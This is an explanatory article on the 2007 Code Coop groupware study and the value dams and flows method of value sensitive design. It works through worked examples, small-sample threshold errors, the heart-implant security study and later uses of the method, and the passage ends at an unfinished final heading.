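# The Code Coop study: value tensions and the value dams and flows method

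## What was Code Coop, and which values were in tension?

Code Coop, also written CodeCOOP, was a knowledge base and code repository for the software engineers of a large company. Engineers could contribute code for colleagues to reuse, and ask and answer technical questions. It was a form of groupware, software that supports people working together. In November 2007, four researchers reported on its design and uptake. They treated the design of this ordinary workplace tool as a problem about values, examining what engineers stood to gain or lose in reputation, privacy and trust by sharing code or admitting ignorance. They also introduced value dams and flows, a rule for choosing among design options by considering first which ones people strongly object to and then which ones people like.

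The researchers used value sensitive design (VSD), an approach that accounts for human values in a principled, systematic way throughout the design of technology. The term comes from the mid-1990s work of Batya Friedman, who set up a VSD lab at the University of Washington in 1999 with Peter Kahn and Alan Borning, as Friedman and Hendry recount in *Value Sensitive Design* (2019). A year before the Code Coop study, Friedman, Kahn and Borning's chapter *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006) explained the approach through three cases: cookie controls in web browsers, a plasma display that gave office workers a "window" on the outside world, and a simulation for urban planning. Those cases raised issues such as informed consent, privacy in public and fairness. Code Coop applied the approach to programmers' daily work, where the stakes are smaller and more familiar.

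### The authors and the company

According to its subtitle, *Value Tensions in Design* covers how a corporation's groupware was designed, developed and "appropriated", which means how people took the system up and fitted it to their own work. According to the lab's list, *All publications, sorted by year*, Jessica K. Miller, Batya Friedman, Gavin Jancke and Brian Gill wrote the paper, and it appears on pages 281 to 290 of the proceedings of GROUP 2007, a conference on computer support for group work. The conference met on Sanibel Island, Florida, from 4 to 7 November. Another paper from that year, *Tensions across the scales* (Ribes and Finholt, 2007), discusses tensions in the planning of long-lived infrastructure.

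Miller was a student of the VSD lab and had already written with Friedman on informed consent. Gill taught at Seattle Pacific University, and Friedman and Hendry call him the lab's "long-standing and much admired statistician". Jancke came from industry. In a Microsoft Research podcast (2020), he says that about twenty years earlier the laboratory's management gave him two positions and asked him to form a central pool of engineers who would turn researchers' ideas into working software. By 2020 the pool had worked on more than seven hundred projects. These backgrounds suggest that Friedman and Miller brought the method, Gill the statistics, and Jancke the engineering and the access to a company.

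Friedman and Hendry identify the company only as "a large software company". It was very probably Microsoft, though this is inferred from where the authors worked, not from a statement by the lab. Jancke was already running the central engineering group at Microsoft when the paper appeared. Microsoft Research's *Profiles of Women in Computing* also introduces a Jessica Miller who works there as a research software development engineer, but this is weaker evidence because the name is common enough that she may be someone else.

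### The parts of VSD that the case needs

VSD currently defines a value as whatever people find important in their lives, with particular weight on moral and ethical concerns. The definition was narrower in 1997, when Friedman set aside merely personal preferences, such as drinking tea instead of soda, and concentrated on human welfare and justice. The broader definition matters for Code Coop. Friedman and Hendry reprint a table of thirteen values that system design often touches, including privacy, trust, autonomy and accountability. It omits reputation and awareness, which means knowing what one's colleagues are doing. Someone who considered only the values in the table would have missed half of what troubled the engineers. Under the broader definition, what counts as a value depends on what matters to the people in each project, and in this one professional standing mattered a good deal.

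VSD considers the values of two kinds of stakeholders. Direct stakeholders use the system. Indirect stakeholders rarely or never use it but are affected by it, as a patient is when a hospital adopts a new medical records system. For Code Coop, Friedman and Hendry name three direct roles: people who contribute code, people who ask questions, and people who reuse what others have contributed. A manager who never opened the repository but looked at its usage figures before an annual review would be an indirect stakeholder, as would a customer whose product contained code reused from the repository.

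One person can hold several of these roles. An engineer may contribute a routine on Monday and ask an elementary question about somebody else's on Tuesday. Many of the conflicts therefore occur within a single person, rather than between separate groups of contributors and questioners whose interests the designers had to balance. VSD also asks designers to consider people who use a system in unintended ways. Friedman and Hendry give the example of uncooperative employees who work together to game groupware. In a repository that rewards contributions, colleagues might upload trivial code and download each other's files.

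VSD projects combine three sorts of inquiry. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, describe them as follows:

- A conceptual investigation analyses the ideas at issue. Who are the stakeholders, which values does the system touch, and what do words such as "trust" mean here? Naming the three roles in Code Coop is work of this kind.
- An empirical investigation studies the people and their setting, by any suitable method from the social sciences. The Code Coop team surveyed engineers about possible features and policies.
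- A technical investigation studies the technology itself, either by analysing how existing features help or hinder a value or by designing new ones. A choice about whether the software should accept anonymous posts belongs here.

The investigations can be done in any order. Code Coop began with a technical investigation, whereas other projects from the same lab started with interviews or philosophical analysis. The boundaries between the types are also looser than the list implies. *Integrating Technical with Other Investigations*, a University of Washington handout from a course that Friedman and Borning taught in 2009, classifies the engineers' views as empirical, the choice of features as technical, and the evaluation of the running system as empirical. It also classifies the company's management policy as empirical, which is a little odd because the team was shaping that policy as well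 as observing it. The handout mentions no conceptual investigation for Code Coop, and its writer admits to not knowing which label fits another project on the reading list. The labels matter little as long as a team asks people about the features it builds, and works out what the software can do when it asks them about values.

### The tensions

A value tension is a case where supporting one value, or one person's values, puts pressure on another. VSD writers first spoke of trade-offs, then of value conflicts, and then of tensions. Friedman and Hendry think the choice of word affects what designers look for. A designer who believes she faces a trade-off between privacy and security will expect to give up some of one to get more of the other, and may never look for an arrangement that keeps both. The word "tension" allows for such an arrangement without implying that one always exists. Value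 tensions remain difficult for the field, and Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) included them among the eight grand challenges they set out for it.

An old problem with shared repositories underlay the tensions in Code Coop. Jonathan Grudin, who studied why groupware fails, had pointed out in 1988 that a few people do most of the work in such systems while many others benefit. For example, if an engineer spends an afternoon tidying and documenting a routine, and twenty colleagues each save an hour by reusing it, the company gains time overall but the engineer loses an afternoon. Friedman and Hendry, who cite Grudin's argument, add that these systems often fall into disuse, partly because incentives are poor and designers neglect reputation and privacy. On this account, the engineers' values directly affected whether Code Coop would have any content.

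Sharing code can build an engineer's reputation, because colleagues see the work, rely on it, and remember who wrote it. Asking a naive question can damage that reputation, and a question in a knowledge base stays there for later readers, who may include the people who decide on promotions. Contributors therefore have a reason to want names attached to everything, and questioners have a reason to want them removed. Because reputation is at stake on both sides, designers can't settle the tension by ranking reputation above or below another value. Contributors also take a risk, since a signed routine with a bad bug can hurt their reputation.

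Janet Davis, another former student of the lab, showed what was distinctive about Code Coop by comparing it with BlueReach, a knowledge-sharing system conceived as persuasive technology, meaning technology intended to change how people behave. BlueReach's makers treated reputation mainly as a motive for sharing. Code Coop's designers saw the motive too, but they also treated reputation as something the system could harm. A designer who sees reputation only as a motive has reason to display names and scores as prominently as possible, while one who also considers harm has to ask whom the display will hurt. In a question-and-answer system, it is most likely to hurt the people asking questions, and if they stay silent, the experts have nothing to answer.

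**Anonymity and trust.** The obvious remedy is to let people post anonymously. This protects their privacy, which VSD understands as a person's claim to determine what information about himself or herself reaches others, but it makes posts harder to trust for the people who rely on them. Friedman, Kahn and their colleague Daniel Howe had earlier analysed trust as a relation between people, in which one person is vulnerable to another and believes the other will not do harm. To trust in this sense, someone has to judge what harm might come, how much goodwill the other person has, and whether a given harm would fall outside the relationship. An engineer who reads an unsigned answer can judge the potential harm, because she knows what will happen to her program if the advice is wrong, but she has very little information for judging the writer's goodwill.

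The loss from anonymity may be modest for code, because an engineer can test it whoever wrote it. It is larger for advice that can't be checked quickly, such as a warning that a component will not survive heavy use, because the reader wants to know whether the writer maintains the component or merely dislikes it. The loss is also larger for answers than for questions. Readers have to take a good deal on trust in an anonymous answer, but nothing in an anonymous question except perhaps that the asker really needs help. Friedman and Hendry describe a general way to ease such tensions, which is to permit anonymity for some kinds of information and require a known source for others.

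Anonymity also has a drawback for contributors. In *Return on Investment and Organizational Adoption*, Grudin notes that anonymous idea generation might discourage an inventive person who wants credit. The same paper retells a story about an electronic meeting in which someone anonymously criticised the interface of a new system. The company's founder, who had been convinced that the technology would improve performance, pounded on his PC and announced that nobody would leave the room until he knew who had written the comment. No one spoke, and he ended the meeting. One anecdote about a meeting proves nothing about code repositories, but it shows how anonymity can protect a junior person at the expense of the prestige of a senior one, who often decides whether the software stays.

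**Awareness and privacy.** Contributors have good reasons to want to know who uses their code. They can see whether the effort was worthwhile, show the reuse at review time, and warn users when they find a fault. People who reuse code may want privacy because a record of what they borrowed can suggest that they could not write it themselves, particularly if a manager reads it. So contributors and managers tend to favor awareness, while re-users tend to favor privacy, though a contributor who also borrows code will have reasons to want both.

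Friedman and Hendry describe a newspaper that handled this tension badly. Reporters liked to keep drafts to themselves until they were ready, and editors liked to know how stories were coming along. A new computer system let editors open reporters' files without asking or telling them. When the reporters found out, some began hiding drafts in files with obscure names. The parallel with Code Coop is imperfect, because editors have an authority over reporters that one engineer seldom has over another, but engineers could react similarly. An engineer who dislikes being watched can get the code from a friend down the corridor, in which case the repository has no record of the exchange and the contributor learns less than before.

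Some designers have handled conflicts between awareness and privacy by always giving one priority over the other. A notification service that Ludwin Fuchs developed in 1999 for collaborative work let an individual's wish for privacy override the group's wish to know. That rule suits a system in which the watchers lose only a convenience. In Code Coop it would have most hurt the contributors, who already contributed the most for the least return, and for whom evidence that others used their code was one of the few rewards. It was hard to determine how much they needed to know, and how much the people reusing their code would tolerate, without asking them, so the team surveyed the engineers about possible features and policies.

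## How did the team turn the tensions into features and company policy?

Before surveying anyone, the team identified possible software features, such as anonymous posts and usage statistics that colleagues could see, and possible management policies, such as counting the effort of contributing in an engineer's performance evaluation. The team then surveyed the engineers about both, chose among the options using the value dams and flows rule, built the system, and deployed it in one unit of the company. Management later decided to release it much more widely.

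Friedman and Hendry tell the story in roughly this order. The lab's later accounts leave out most of the numbers, including how many engineers received the survey, how many answered, what share liked or opposed each option, and how many people used Code Coop once it was running. They also don't include the questionnaire. Readers can follow the reasoning behind the design but have few figures for judging its success.

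### Asking about features

The team surveyed engineers about particular features and policies. For example, engineers might have read a description of an unsigned reply and rated how much less they would trust it, on a scale from 1 to 5. (This wording is illustrative, not quoted from the survey.) If the team had instead asked whether privacy matters more than trust, most engineers would presumably have answered that both matter. That answer would not have helped the designers decide whether to allow anonymous posts, or whether to allow them for questions but not for answers.

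People are also not very good at reporting their values when asked. In their 2017 survey of methods, Friedman and colleagues warn that people have ideas about trust or privacy that they cannot reflect on directly, so a question such as "What is trust?" often yields little. They recommend asking about a hypothetical situation, an everyday event or a task. Their advice concerns interviews, but it seems to apply even more to questionnaires, where nobody is present to notice when a respondent interprets a question oddly.

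Another advantage is that people can agree on a feature without agreeing on the reason for it. Friedman and Hendry give the example of a system that runs a household's water heater and dishwasher at off-peak times. One member wants to save money and another energy, and both can accept the same design. In Code Coop, a new engineer might want anonymous questions to hide her inexperience, while a senior one might want them because a question under his name would start rumors about his project. The designers don't have to reconcile the two engineers' views of privacy before they build the feature.

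Asking for ratings doesn't uncover people's reasons, which sometimes point to a better design. Friedman and colleagues describe how an older person might object to a video system that lets relatives check on her. Asked why, she explains that she is happy for them to know she has visitors, but not who the visitors are. If she had only said no to the cameras, designers would have missed the obvious compromise of showing that she has visitors without identifying them. Similarly, an engineer who objects to usage statistics might mind only the inclusion of names. The system could then tell a contributor that forty people had used a routine without naming them.

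Graded questions can recover some of this. In a study of online public records, researchers asked people how comfortable they would be with a search by state, city, neighborhood, home address, and a person's full name. A team with Code Coop's problem could ask about usage figures visible only to the contributor, then to the contributor's manager, and then to the whole company. It is not clear from the later accounts whether Miller and her co-authors graded their questions this way.

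### Software and policy together

The resulting design combined technical features with management policies. Friedman and colleagues mention features that let people post anonymously and gave feedback on how often a contribution was used. They also mention policies on "how, if at all," the company would reward contributors in annual performance reviews. They do not say what the company decided, and neither do Friedman and Hendry, who list credit in evaluations among the policies that the team considered.

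The team had reason to change company policy as well as the software. If it had changed only the software, a contributor's reputation among colleagues might have risen, but her standing at her performance review would have fallen if her manager looked only at the product she was hired to work on.

Suppose management had changed only the review policy, announcing that contributions would count. Without usage figures, managers would have to judge how useful a contribution was from engineers' own accounts, or from the number of files uploaded, which is easy to inflate. The policy also wouldn't help the people asking questions, because even if a manager promised to ignore a naive question at review time, the rest of the department would still remember who asked it.

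The features and company policy also constrain each other. An engineer who answers a question anonymously gets no credit unless the system keeps a private record of who wrote the answer. Someone in the company can look up that record, so the engineer's anonymity depends on the rule about who may see it. The decision about anonymous posts, which appears on the screen as a checkbox, is therefore partly a decision about management policy.

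Software can also change a company's social arrangements without anyone deciding to change them. Friedman and Hendry point to e-mail systems in strictly hierarchical organizations, where junior staff can write to their own boss and perhaps to one or two levels above, but no higher. Software shaped by the hierarchy now helps to maintain it. Public usage statistics could have had a similar effect in Code Coop, because they rank engineers whether or not management asked for a ranking. Designing the technology and the rules around it at the same time, which VSD writers call the co-evolution of technology and social structure, at least brings such effects up for discussion early.

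When the options conflicted, the team favored the contributors in both the software and the policies, because they put in so much and got so little back. This doesn't quite fit the 2017 survey, in which Friedman and colleagues describe a successful balance among reputation, privacy and awareness. If the design suited contributors best, the people who reused code may have given something up, perhaps some privacy about what they borrowed. The later accounts don't cover what they may have given up or whether they minded.

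### Did the deployment succeed?

Friedman and Hendry offer evidence that it did. The unit for which the team designed Code Coop adopted it successfully, and management then decided to release it across an organization of more than 30,000 software engineers.

Uptake is a reasonable measure for this kind of system, because knowledge bases often fail through disuse. But "successfully" could mean that nearly everyone in the unit used the system daily or that a committed minority used it steadily, and without a usage figure we can't tell which. The wider release shows that managers who had seen the system working thought it worth offering to 30,000 engineers, but it doesn't show how many of them ever opened it.

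The book that reports the study's success is not an independent source, since Friedman helped to write both it and the original paper. Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022), who are outside the lab, cite the study in *Practitioners Versus Users* as a demonstration that VSD can ease tensions among stakeholders, but they don't test the result. Their own findings give some reason for caution about relying on the judgment of those in charge. They interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners about the recommender systems on Chinese platforms that sell meals, travel and other local services. The practitioners had made various efforts to protect values such as privacy and trustworthiness, but the users thought those efforts insufficient. Managers at Code Coop's company could likewise have been satisfied with the repository while some engineers still did not dare to ask a question in it.

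The best available comparison is the one Davis makes with BlueReach in Friedman and Hendry's book. Researchers found only after BlueReach's "less-than-successful deployment" that fear of harm to reputation was stopping people from using the system. The Code Coop team had found the same fear before it built anything. This contrast is suggestive and fits the account of the tensions well. But different teams built the two systems, which must have differed in much besides the timing of the research, and no unit of the software company received a version of Code Coop without the protections. The quality of the code in the repository or the support of senior managers might explain a good part of the difference in outcome.

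The standard of proof in 2007 was modest. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) reports that many people had once claimed designers could not deal with values explicitly at all, so early VSD projects counted as successes if they showed that it was possible. Code Coop met that standard, and did so in a commercial company. It is harder to establish whether the engineers were better off than they would have been with an ordinary repository, and uptake and a management decision are not enough to show it.

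### Lessons for industry

**Inquiring before building** is the lesson with the most direct support, which comes from BlueReach. A survey about anonymous posts takes much less work than removing names from a live system after people have embarrassed themselves in it. But Friedman and colleagues note that unexpected values and tensions often still emerge after release, and they advise designers to keep the underlying architecture flexible enough to respond. The builders of UrbanSim, a simulation for urban planning, used agile programming partly for this reason.

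**A team benefits from knowing what it has the power to change.** Programmers can add anonymous posting themselves, but they can't rewrite the annual review. If the team asks engineers about a review policy that management will never adopt, it wastes their answers and probably some of their goodwill. Code Coop had an unusual advantage in Jancke, its co-author from industry. Most people who raise values at work are less well placed. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) gathers research on the obstacles they face, including weak organizational support, differences in social power, business priorities that shape technical discussions, and work that often goes unseen. Engineers have a similar problem when their reusable code never appears in a review.

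A team that lacks the authority it needs can sometimes draw on another source of authority. Friedman and Hendry describe a location-aware phone application whose developers wanted its privacy protections to remain when other programmers adapted the open-source code. The developers couldn't supervise those programmers, so a legal team wrote the protections into the software license.

Involving management is useful but requires some care. Only management could give contributors credit at review time, but managers are also the people a nervous questioner least wants reading the questions. A VSD technique that may help is to list separately the values the project officially supports, the values the designers personally hold, and the values of everyone else the system affects. In UrbanSim, the designers leaned toward environmental protection, but the project had promised to represent all sides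 fairly, so the team set up periodic design reviews to hold itself to that promise. If a company commits in writing to protecting people who ask questions, a designer can cite that commitment when a manager later wants to see their names.

Friedman and colleagues advise that people with little control over a system should be able to raise concerns in "as risk-free a manner as possible". This matters especially in a case like Code Coop, where asking a junior engineer whether contributions should count in performance reviews means asking what she thinks of how her own boss assesses people. Anonymous answers help, but members of a team of four may soon work out who objected, so managers should see only totals from larger groups. The accounts of Code Coop do not describe how the team protected its respondents. This omission is typical of the field, if Friedman, Harbers and colleagues are right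 that many VSD projects have assumed that company policies and the researchers' own practices would support "doing the right thing".

The same paper lists professional practice and industry appropriation among its grand challenges, which suggests that little of this work had become routine fourteen years after Code Coop. Its contributors want VSD to fit in with established engineering methods, concrete guidelines for every stage of design, and clarity about who in a company should be responsible for the work. They ask whether firms need a "chief value officer". Code Coop helps most with the fit with engineering, because its surveys ended in a choice of features, which any software team knows how to use. It helps less with responsibility, because the project could draw on a university lab. An ordinary company would have to decide which of its employees runs the survey and what happens when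 the answers are inconvenient.

*Human Connection as the Design Goal* (Verwijs, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, also examines reputation and recognition, but on platforms where people from different organizations work together. Verwijs interviewed nine people, held a focus group, and worked with Alkemio, one such platform. The participants were skeptical of quantitative tracking and automated recognition, which they found hollow and demotivating. They wanted acknowledgment from someone who had engaged with their work. These findings raise a doubt about Code Coop's approach, but they can't overturn a result from a deployed system, because the sample is small and Verwijs did not test the proposed features with users.

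This criticism applies less to feedback on reuse than to most numbers, because Verwijs recommends recognizing people for how useful their contributions are rather than how active they are, and reuse is at least a rough sign of usefulness. The criticism still applies if a manager reads only the total. A better review might include comments from colleagues who relied on the code. The settings also differ, since an engineer whose promotion depends on an annual review may find a usage count hollow and still want it in her file.

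Verwijs also found that privacy conflicted with the visibility that reputation requires, and chose to make contributions visible by default while letting people opt out. That default would have suited Code Coop's contributors, who mostly wanted their names on their work, but it would have served questioners poorly. An engineer who forgot to opt out would notice only after her colleagues had read the question.

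## How does the value dams and flows method work?

The team used the value dams and flows method to turn the engineers' ratings into a design. Friedman and colleagues recommend the method when designers have to narrow a list of options that favor different values. Designers first remove every value dam, which is an option that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to. Among the remaining options, they prioritize the value flows, which a good percentage of stakeholders find appealing.

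The 2007 paper defined a flow slightly differently, as something that "for value reasons, a large percentage of stakeholders would like to see included" (quoted in *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design*). By that definition, a popular color scheme would not be a flow if engineers liked it only for its looks. The later definition omits this condition, perhaps because it is hard to tell from survey ratings why people like something.

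The same article gives examples from Code Coop. The privacy dams included logging users' searches and queries, and the awareness flows included reports of how often people used a contribution and how users ranked posts. Usage reports don't depend on search logs, so the team could address the tension between privacy and awareness without deciding which mattered more.

### The procedure

1. List the options, putting software features and company policies on the same list.
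2. Ask stakeholders about each option separately. For each one, work out the share who strongly object and the share who find it appealing.
3. Remove the dams.
4. Give priority to the flows among the options that are left.

The rule needs two numbers. Call the dam threshold *d* and the threshold for appeal *f*. Then:

- If the share of strong objectors is *d* or more, remove the option.
- If the share of strong objectors is below *d* and the share who find the option appealing is *f* or more, give it priority.
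- If both shares are below their thresholds, the option is allowed but has no priority. The team can build it if there is time.

VSD projects have set *d* at roughly 7 to 10%, a range Friedman and colleagues describe as a heuristic. They call the right value an open research question and give no figure for *f* beyond "a good percentage". The vagueness about *f* matters less, because *f* only affects which of the options permitted by *d* the team builds first.

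The word "strongly" also implies a threshold, though a less visible one. If a survey uses a scale from 1 to 5, as in Friedman and Hendry's example about trusting anonymous replies, the team has to decide which answers count as strong objections. Suppose that 3% of engineers choose the most negative answer and another 6% choose the next one. The share of strong objectors is 3% if only the most negative answer counts and 9% if both do. With *d* at 7%, the option survives only in the first case.

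The team also needs to choose the list of options carefully, because the rule can remove all of them. Suppose the options are to allow or forbid anonymous replies in a knowledge base. If 8% of engineers strongly object to allowing them and 9% strongly object to forbidding them, a threshold of 7% removes both options, and the rule doesn't cover what to do next. The team would have to think of a third option, such as hiding the writer's name from readers but not from a moderator, and ask the engineers about that as well.

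### A worked example

In this invented example, 100 engineers rate five options for a repository like Code Coop, and the team sets *f* at 50%.

| Option | Strongly object | Find it appealing | Result at *d* = 7% | Result at *d* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on how often people use a contribution | 2% | 71% | Flow | Flow |
| Anonymous questions | 3% | 62% | Flow | Flow |
| Anonymous replies | 8% | 58% | Dam | Flow |
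| Contributions counted in performance reviews | 22% | 55% | Dam | Dam |
| Monthly digest of new posts | 1% | 18% | Allowed, no priority | Allowed, no priority |

Few engineers mind usage feedback or anonymous questions, and most want them, so the team builds them first under either threshold.

The review policy is a dam even though a majority of engineers like it. Twenty-two engineers strongly object to it, more than twice as many as the higher threshold requires, and the rule would remove it even if the other 78 all found it appealing.

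The team drops anonymous replies if *d* is 7% but makes them a priority if *d* is 10%. The method has no intermediate result, such as treating them with caution, although eight objectors and 58 supporters might seem to call for one. A sensible team would notice that the option is close to the threshold and ask the eight engineers what bothers them. If the objectors are worried about bad advice from people they can't identify, the team could propose anonymous replies that other engineers must confirm, and survey people about that version.

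The digest annoys almost nobody and excites few people, so the team may include it, but not at the expense of a flow. Changing *f* would alter such priorities without removing anything. For example, with the higher dam threshold and *f* at 60%, anonymous replies would lose their priority but remain allowed.

### Why objections come first

A majority vote would give a different design. If the team built every option that more than half the engineers found appealing, it would include the review policy and reject the digest. A majority vote ignores how much the non-supporters mind, so the 22 engineers who strongly object to the review policy count the same as the 81 who have no strong feeling about the digest.

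Averaging takes some account of strength of feeling, but it lets supporters cancel out objectors. Suppose that everyone who finds an option appealing gives it 5, every strong objector gives it 1, and everyone else gives it 3. The five options then score as follows:

| Option | Average score |
|---|---|
| Usage feedback | 4.38 |
| Anonymous questions | 4.18 |
| Anonymous replies | 4.00 |
| Contributions counted in reviews | 3.66 |
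| Monthly digest | 3.34 |

The review policy scores higher than the digest, but its score doesn't show that more than a fifth of the engineers strongly oppose it. Under the dams and flows rule, supporters can't offset objectors in this way.

Giving dams priority over flows matters more than the order of the steps. A team that looked for appealing options first and then removed the dams would end up with the same flows. But removing dams first saves designers from planning features they will have to drop.

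One argument for giving objections this power is that it protects minorities. Denning, Kramer and colleagues (2014), in *CPS*, used an adapted version of the method to study what 24 medical providers thought of security systems for heart implants. They required a high level of satisfaction to call a system well liked but a lower level of opposition to call it problematic, out of respect for stakeholders who might be in the minority.

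Groupware gives another reason to weigh strong objections more heavily than strong support. An engineer who loves a feature that the team leaves out loses a convenience, but one who strongly objects to a feature that the team includes may stop contributing, and then everyone loses her code. She can't avoid a review policy by staying away from the repository, since the policy applies whether or not she contributes. The argument is weaker when the missing feature protects people, as anonymity protects a newcomer with a naive question. Whether a small minority should be able to overrule a majority is also a moral question, which can't be settled by arithmetic.

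### What small samples do to the thresholds

Percentages look more precise than they are in a small survey. Among 13 people, one objector is 7.7% and two are 15.4%, so one person can remove any option if *d* is 7%, but it takes two if *d* is 10% or 15%.

Chance matters a good deal in a group this small. Suppose that 5% of all the engineers in a company strongly object to a feature. With *d* at 7%, a survey of everyone would leave the feature in the design. But a random sample of 13 has about a 49% chance of including at least one objector, and one is enough to remove the feature.

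A sample of 20 is better but still unreliable. With *d* at 10%, two objectors remove an option. If 5% of the population object, the chance of finding at least two objectors in the sample is one minus the chances of finding none and of finding exactly one:

1 − 0.95²⁰ − (20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹) ≈ 0.26

So the team would wrongly remove the option about 26% of the time. If it tested ten such options, it would wrongly remove two or three on average.

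The opposite mistake is also common. If 15% of the population object, the option should go. It survives if the sample includes no objectors or only one:

0.85²⁰ + (20 × 0.15 × 0.85¹⁹) ≈ 0.18

The team would keep it about 18% of the time. With a random sample of 100 and the same threshold, the two error rates fall to about 3% and 6%.

These figures assume that every engineer is equally likely to answer. If the people who fear exposure also avoid surveys, surveying more engineers won't reach them. A team that can reach only a dozen or so people would do better to discuss each objection than to compare the percentage who object with *d*.

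### Choosing a set of designs instead of one

Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010) worked with a group of about this size in *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* and adapted the method to their problem. Some implanted heart devices communicate wirelessly so doctors can adjust them without surgery. In 2008, researchers including some of the same team had shown that a person with cheap home-made equipment could change the settings on one model or make it deliver a large shock. A security system must keep such people out but, in an emergency, let in hospital staff who have never met the patient.

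The researchers interviewed patients at a Boston clinic and reported on 13 of them, whose average age was about 68. They showed each patient mock-ups of eight security systems and asked which ones the patient liked, disliked and would choose. They could not classify two patients' answers, which left ratings from 11.

| Security system | Liked | Disliked |
|---|---|---|
| Medical alert bracelet engraved with a password | 0 | 3 |
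| Visible tattoo of a password | 1 | 6 |
| Tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light | 2 | 3 |
| Wristband that blocks strangers until someone removes it | 0 | 4 |
| The same wristband, with a magnet alarm and automatic emergency calls | 5 | 3 |
| The same wristband, with extra functions the patient picks | 0 | 4 |
| Implant that detects an emergency and opens access | 3 | 2 |
| Device that medical staff hold against the patient's body | 3 | 0 |

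Patients had very different reasons for their dislikes. A Jewish patient associated a tattoo on the arm with concentration camps. Another did not want to wear a wristband that would show people something was wrong with him or her. Some objected to the self-opening implant because it would change its settings without notifying them.

If the researchers had treated each dislike as a strong objection and set *d* anywhere from 7 to 10%, they would have removed every system except the device held against the body. No patient disliked that device, but only three of the 11 liked it.

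Denning and colleagues used this device as a starting point instead. At a minimum, they wanted every patient to have at least one system they did not actively dislike, and the device achieved that by itself. They then added the wristband with the alarm and emergency calls, which was the most liked of the eight systems. With these two, seven patients had a system they liked. Adding the ultraviolet tattoo raised the number to nine. The other two patients had liked none of the eight systems, so no combination could have satisfied them.

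The researchers chose the ultraviolet tattoo even though more patients liked the self-opening implant and fewer disliked it. The two patients who liked the tattoo liked neither of the systems already chosen. The patients who liked the implant tended to like the device held against the body too. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1, when two sets of ratings go in opposite directions, to 1, when they agree completely. The implant and the device had a tau of 0.51, so offering both would mostly have given the same people a second choice.

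When a team chooses one design, it can judge each option by its total support and opposition, because everybody will have to accept the result. When it chooses a set of designs, it should count how many people like an option but liked nothing already in the set. Opposition also matters less. Three of the 11 patients (27%) disliked the wristband, and three disliked the ultraviolet tattoo. That share is far above the usual dam threshold, but a patient who dislikes tattoos can choose something else.

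This reasoning depends on at least one option being acceptable to everybody, and a sample of 11 is too small to establish that. If one patient in ten disliked the device held against the body, a random group of 11 would include no such patient about 31% of the time. When Denning and colleagues later asked the 24 medical providers about similar equipment, a quarter of them disliked it. All six systems in that study would fail a 10% threshold if any dislike counted. The researchers suggested avoiding only three, each disliked by 42% to 54% of the providers. A threshold of 7 to 10% makes sense for strong objections, but it is far too strict for ordinary dislikes.

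Offering several systems also has drawbacks. Staff in an emergency would need extra time to work out which one a patient has, and hospitals would have to buy equipment and train people for all of them. Manufacturers would need regulatory approval for each system. Some patients might also find the choice stressful, or disagree with their doctors about it. A team would have to weigh these drawbacks against the benefit to the two extra patients whom the tattoo satisfied.

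Code Coop could have used the same approach for questions by letting each engineer decide whether to sign their own. It suits replies less well because readers have to accept the writer's choice.

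## Where has the method been used since, and does it hold up?

The heart-implant researchers changed the method so they could offer several designs instead of one. Later teams have changed it in other ways, usually because they worked with small groups and heard people's reasons as well as their ratings.

### Later uses

In *Parenting from the Pocket* (2010), Alexei Czeskis and colleagues considered phone applications that let parents check on a teenager's safety. They interviewed nine teenagers and their parents, then used dams and flows to decide which data an application should not collect at all and, as a middle category, which it should share only in an emergency. A teenager may strongly object to her parents following her location every evening and still want them to find her after a car crash. If researchers ask her only about "location sharing", her objection counts against both uses.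 If they ask about each use separately, only everyday tracking is a dam. With only nine teenagers, the reasons they gave were probably more useful than the number who objected.

Yip, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Co-design Tensions Between Parents, Children, and Researchers Regarding Mobile Health Technology Design*, used the method to sort what families told them. The families, most of them Latino, were helping to design SunSmart, a phone app that teaches children in Los Angeles about sun protection. Twenty-nine children and 25 parents or other caregivers took part in November 2019, and smaller groups continued online after the pandemic began. The researchers grouped the families' comments and ideas into themes, then labeled each smaller theme a flow (an opportunity for the design), a dam (a challenge to it) or a hybrid of the two, and recorded a design decision for each. The hybrid label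 could suit a feature that children enjoy and parents worry about. In this version, designers have to respond to a dam, but they don't necessarily have to remove anything from the design. The researchers found that the labels helped them turn the comments into clear guidelines. They used no threshold, though, so two teams could read the same comments and disagree about which ones are dams.

Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot (2024), in *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework*, replaced the count with a discussion. Their framework is for teams that build chatbots and voice assistants. It brings the builders together with outsiders, such as intended users and subject experts, for three activities:

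1. The outsiders write scenarios about how they would use the system, the builders list what the technology can do, and the two groups match them up.
2. The outsiders identify and rank the values behind the scenarios while the builders write design requirements. Everyone then discusses the requirements, using a large sheet with a dam drawn on it. A requirement passes the dam when the group agrees on it, if necessary after changing it.
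3. Both groups draft conversations with the system and act them out.

In a discussion, participants can question an objector and change the requirement on the spot. But a discussion lacks the privacy of a survey, so someone who would tick "strongly object" on a form may keep quiet in front of the developers and their manager. A confident person, meanwhile, can stall a requirement alone. Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't fully deal with value conflicts or power differences between participants.

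They have proposed an evaluation but not reported results. An independent designer would write a second chatbot script from the same brief without the framework. The intended users would then rate how well each script reflected the workshop's values and their own. Since this would test all three activities together, a good result would not show that the dams and flows discussion had contributed anything.

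Other writers recommend the method without applying it. *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design* (2018) suggests it for software that analyzes students' data, and researchers working on chatbot safety cited it in 2021 as a way to balance values.

Uses from 2025 and 2026 seem scarce. In *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Cociancig and Heuer (2026) reviewed 37 studies, published up to 2024, that applied VSD to AI. Many aimed to resolve value tensions, but they rarely used an explicit method to do so. The exception they describe used a different technique, in which participants rank their value preferences. The review would have missed a framework like Sadek's, because it excluded studies that altered VSD or built it into their own methodology. It still suggests that dams and flows has not become a routine tool, at least in AI.

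### Should a small group be able to block a feature?

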